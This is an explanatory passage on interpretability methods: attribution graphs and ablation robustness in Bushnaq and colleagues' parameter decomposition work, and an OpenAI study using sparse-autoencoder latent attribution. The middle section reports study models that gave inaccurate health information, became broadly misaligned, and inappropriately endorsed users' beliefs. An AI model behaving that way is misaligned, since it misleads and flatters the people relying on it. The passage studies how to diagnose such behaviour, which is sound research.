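Bushnaq and colleagues dropped gradient attributions from the loss but still use them to study how subcomponents interact. They draw attribution graphs, in which each node is a subcomponent at one token and each link shows the estimated influence of one node on another. In one example, the model has to close an angle bracket in a mathematical expression, and two subcomponents in its later layers contributed most to the answer. Ablating one lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, ablating the other lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046.

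The researchers stress that explaining an attribution graph does not explain the model's computation. A full explanation would be an algorithm that could replace the model, with a rule for calculating each node from the nodes before it. An attribution graph gives only the size of each influence for one input, and nobody can calculate the output from it without running the original model.

In the earlier comparison of attribution targets, path contributions were the same for min(1, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) when both inputs were 1, so a graph labelled with them would not distinguish the two functions. A graph labelled with gradients would, but it would show no links for the first function, because that function is saturated at this input. Saturation, which made gradients unreliable in APD's loss, can therefore also make an attribution graph leave out an influence.

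VPD's importances narrow the search for the missing rules by identifying which weights the model needs, but they don't supply the rules either. Researchers still have to work out how those weights interact through the model's non-linear functions, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on this.

### Attributions as a shortlist

Gradient attributions can still be useful where a mistake costs less. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a study from OpenAI, wanted to find which latents caused a language model's bad behaviour. Their SAEs typically have two million latents, so running the model again with each one ablated would be too expensive. They estimated the effect of each ablation from a single gradient:

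−(∇L · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here L is the model's loss on a particular answer, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's decoder direction. The first factor measures how sensitive the loss on that answer is to changes along d, and the second measures how far the activation is from its average along d. For example, if the loss has a slope of −0.2 along d and the activation is 2 above average in that direction, replacing the activation with its average should raise the loss by about 0.4.

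One case study used a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. The researchers collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 latents whose attributions differed most between the good and bad answers. They also selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. Then they steered models with each latent and asked GPT-5 to grade the answers.

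More of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case study, which used 148 pairs of answers to examine a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. The same latent ranked highest in both studies. It was associated with provocative language, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

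Dupre la Tour and Mossing were surprised that the two studies shared a top latent, but not that attribution did better, since ranking by activation difference doesn't select for causes. The attribution ranking also uses pairs of answers from one model, while the activation ranking uses two different models, so the pairing may account for part of the improvement. The study didn't check either ranking against full ablation, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimates were. The researchers note that the estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the average, and that it is poor on the flat part of a sigmoid.

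This is consistent with the case against gradients in APD, because the two methods use gradient attributions differently. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use them to choose which latents to test by steering. Ranking a latent too high wastes one test, although a latent ranked too low is never tested. APD uses attributions to decide which components to train, and no later test corrects the resulting errors in the decomposition. Averaging over many tokens and prompts also reduces noise in the OpenAI ranking, while APD has to choose components for each batch as it trains.

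### Whether surviving every ablation is too strict

The strict condition exists so that explanations of single inputs can be combined. Suppose a model needs one set of subcomponents for one sentence and another for a second. If any combination of unneeded subcomponents can be kept or removed without changing the output, the two sets together will still produce the right output for both sentences. A researcher could then combine explanations of single predictions into an account of how the model closes brackets in general, and eventually of the whole model.

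Without the condition, a decomposition could be a lookup table. In an example from the VPD paper, each training input gets its own component, a set of weights constructed to produce the right output, and one last component makes the total match the original model. Every output is correct with only one component active, but the components don't explain how the model works and would not apply to new inputs. Activating a second component would usually make the output wrong.

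But some networks that seem to have a valid decomposition would fail the strict test. Bushnaq and colleagues point to theoretical models with more circuits than neurons, in which unused circuits add a little noise to the output. Suppose 500 unneeded subcomponents each add 0.01 to an output and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Their total effect is zero when all of them are on or all of them are off. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.09, but an adversary that ablates only the subcomponents with negative effects shifts it by 5.

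Such a mask is specific to one input, and on another input with different signs it would typically shift the output by only about 0.2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r across a whole batch in their evaluations, so that it has to find systematic flaws in the decomposition. They compare this to editing a model to forget some biology. The edit would ablate the same subcomponents on every input, and an unlucky interaction with the noise on a few inputs would matter little.

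Splitting components into rank-one pieces also makes the test stricter. A rank-two component needs a single mask, but its two subcomponents have separate masks, so the adversary can ablate one without the other. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, and the researchers don't know whether this causes problems in practice.

Strictness also affects how readable an explanation is. Pruning the graph for the angle bracket with the importances directly as masks left 14 subcomponents, which were enough to predict the bracket but failed completely under adversarial masks. Pruning with adversarial masks gave a much larger graph. A similar graph, for predicting the bracket at an earlier point in the same expression, had 162 subcomponents. The small graph identifies some of the main pathways, but it is not a reliable guide to what would happen if other parts of the model changed.

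Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring it for the ablations someone might realistically perform on the inputs they care about. When explanations are combined, those ablations are fairly specific, because they keep the subcomponents needed for other inputs and remove the rest. The researchers propose directing the adversary towards such combinations in future work, which would test the condition's purpose more directly than searching every possible mask.
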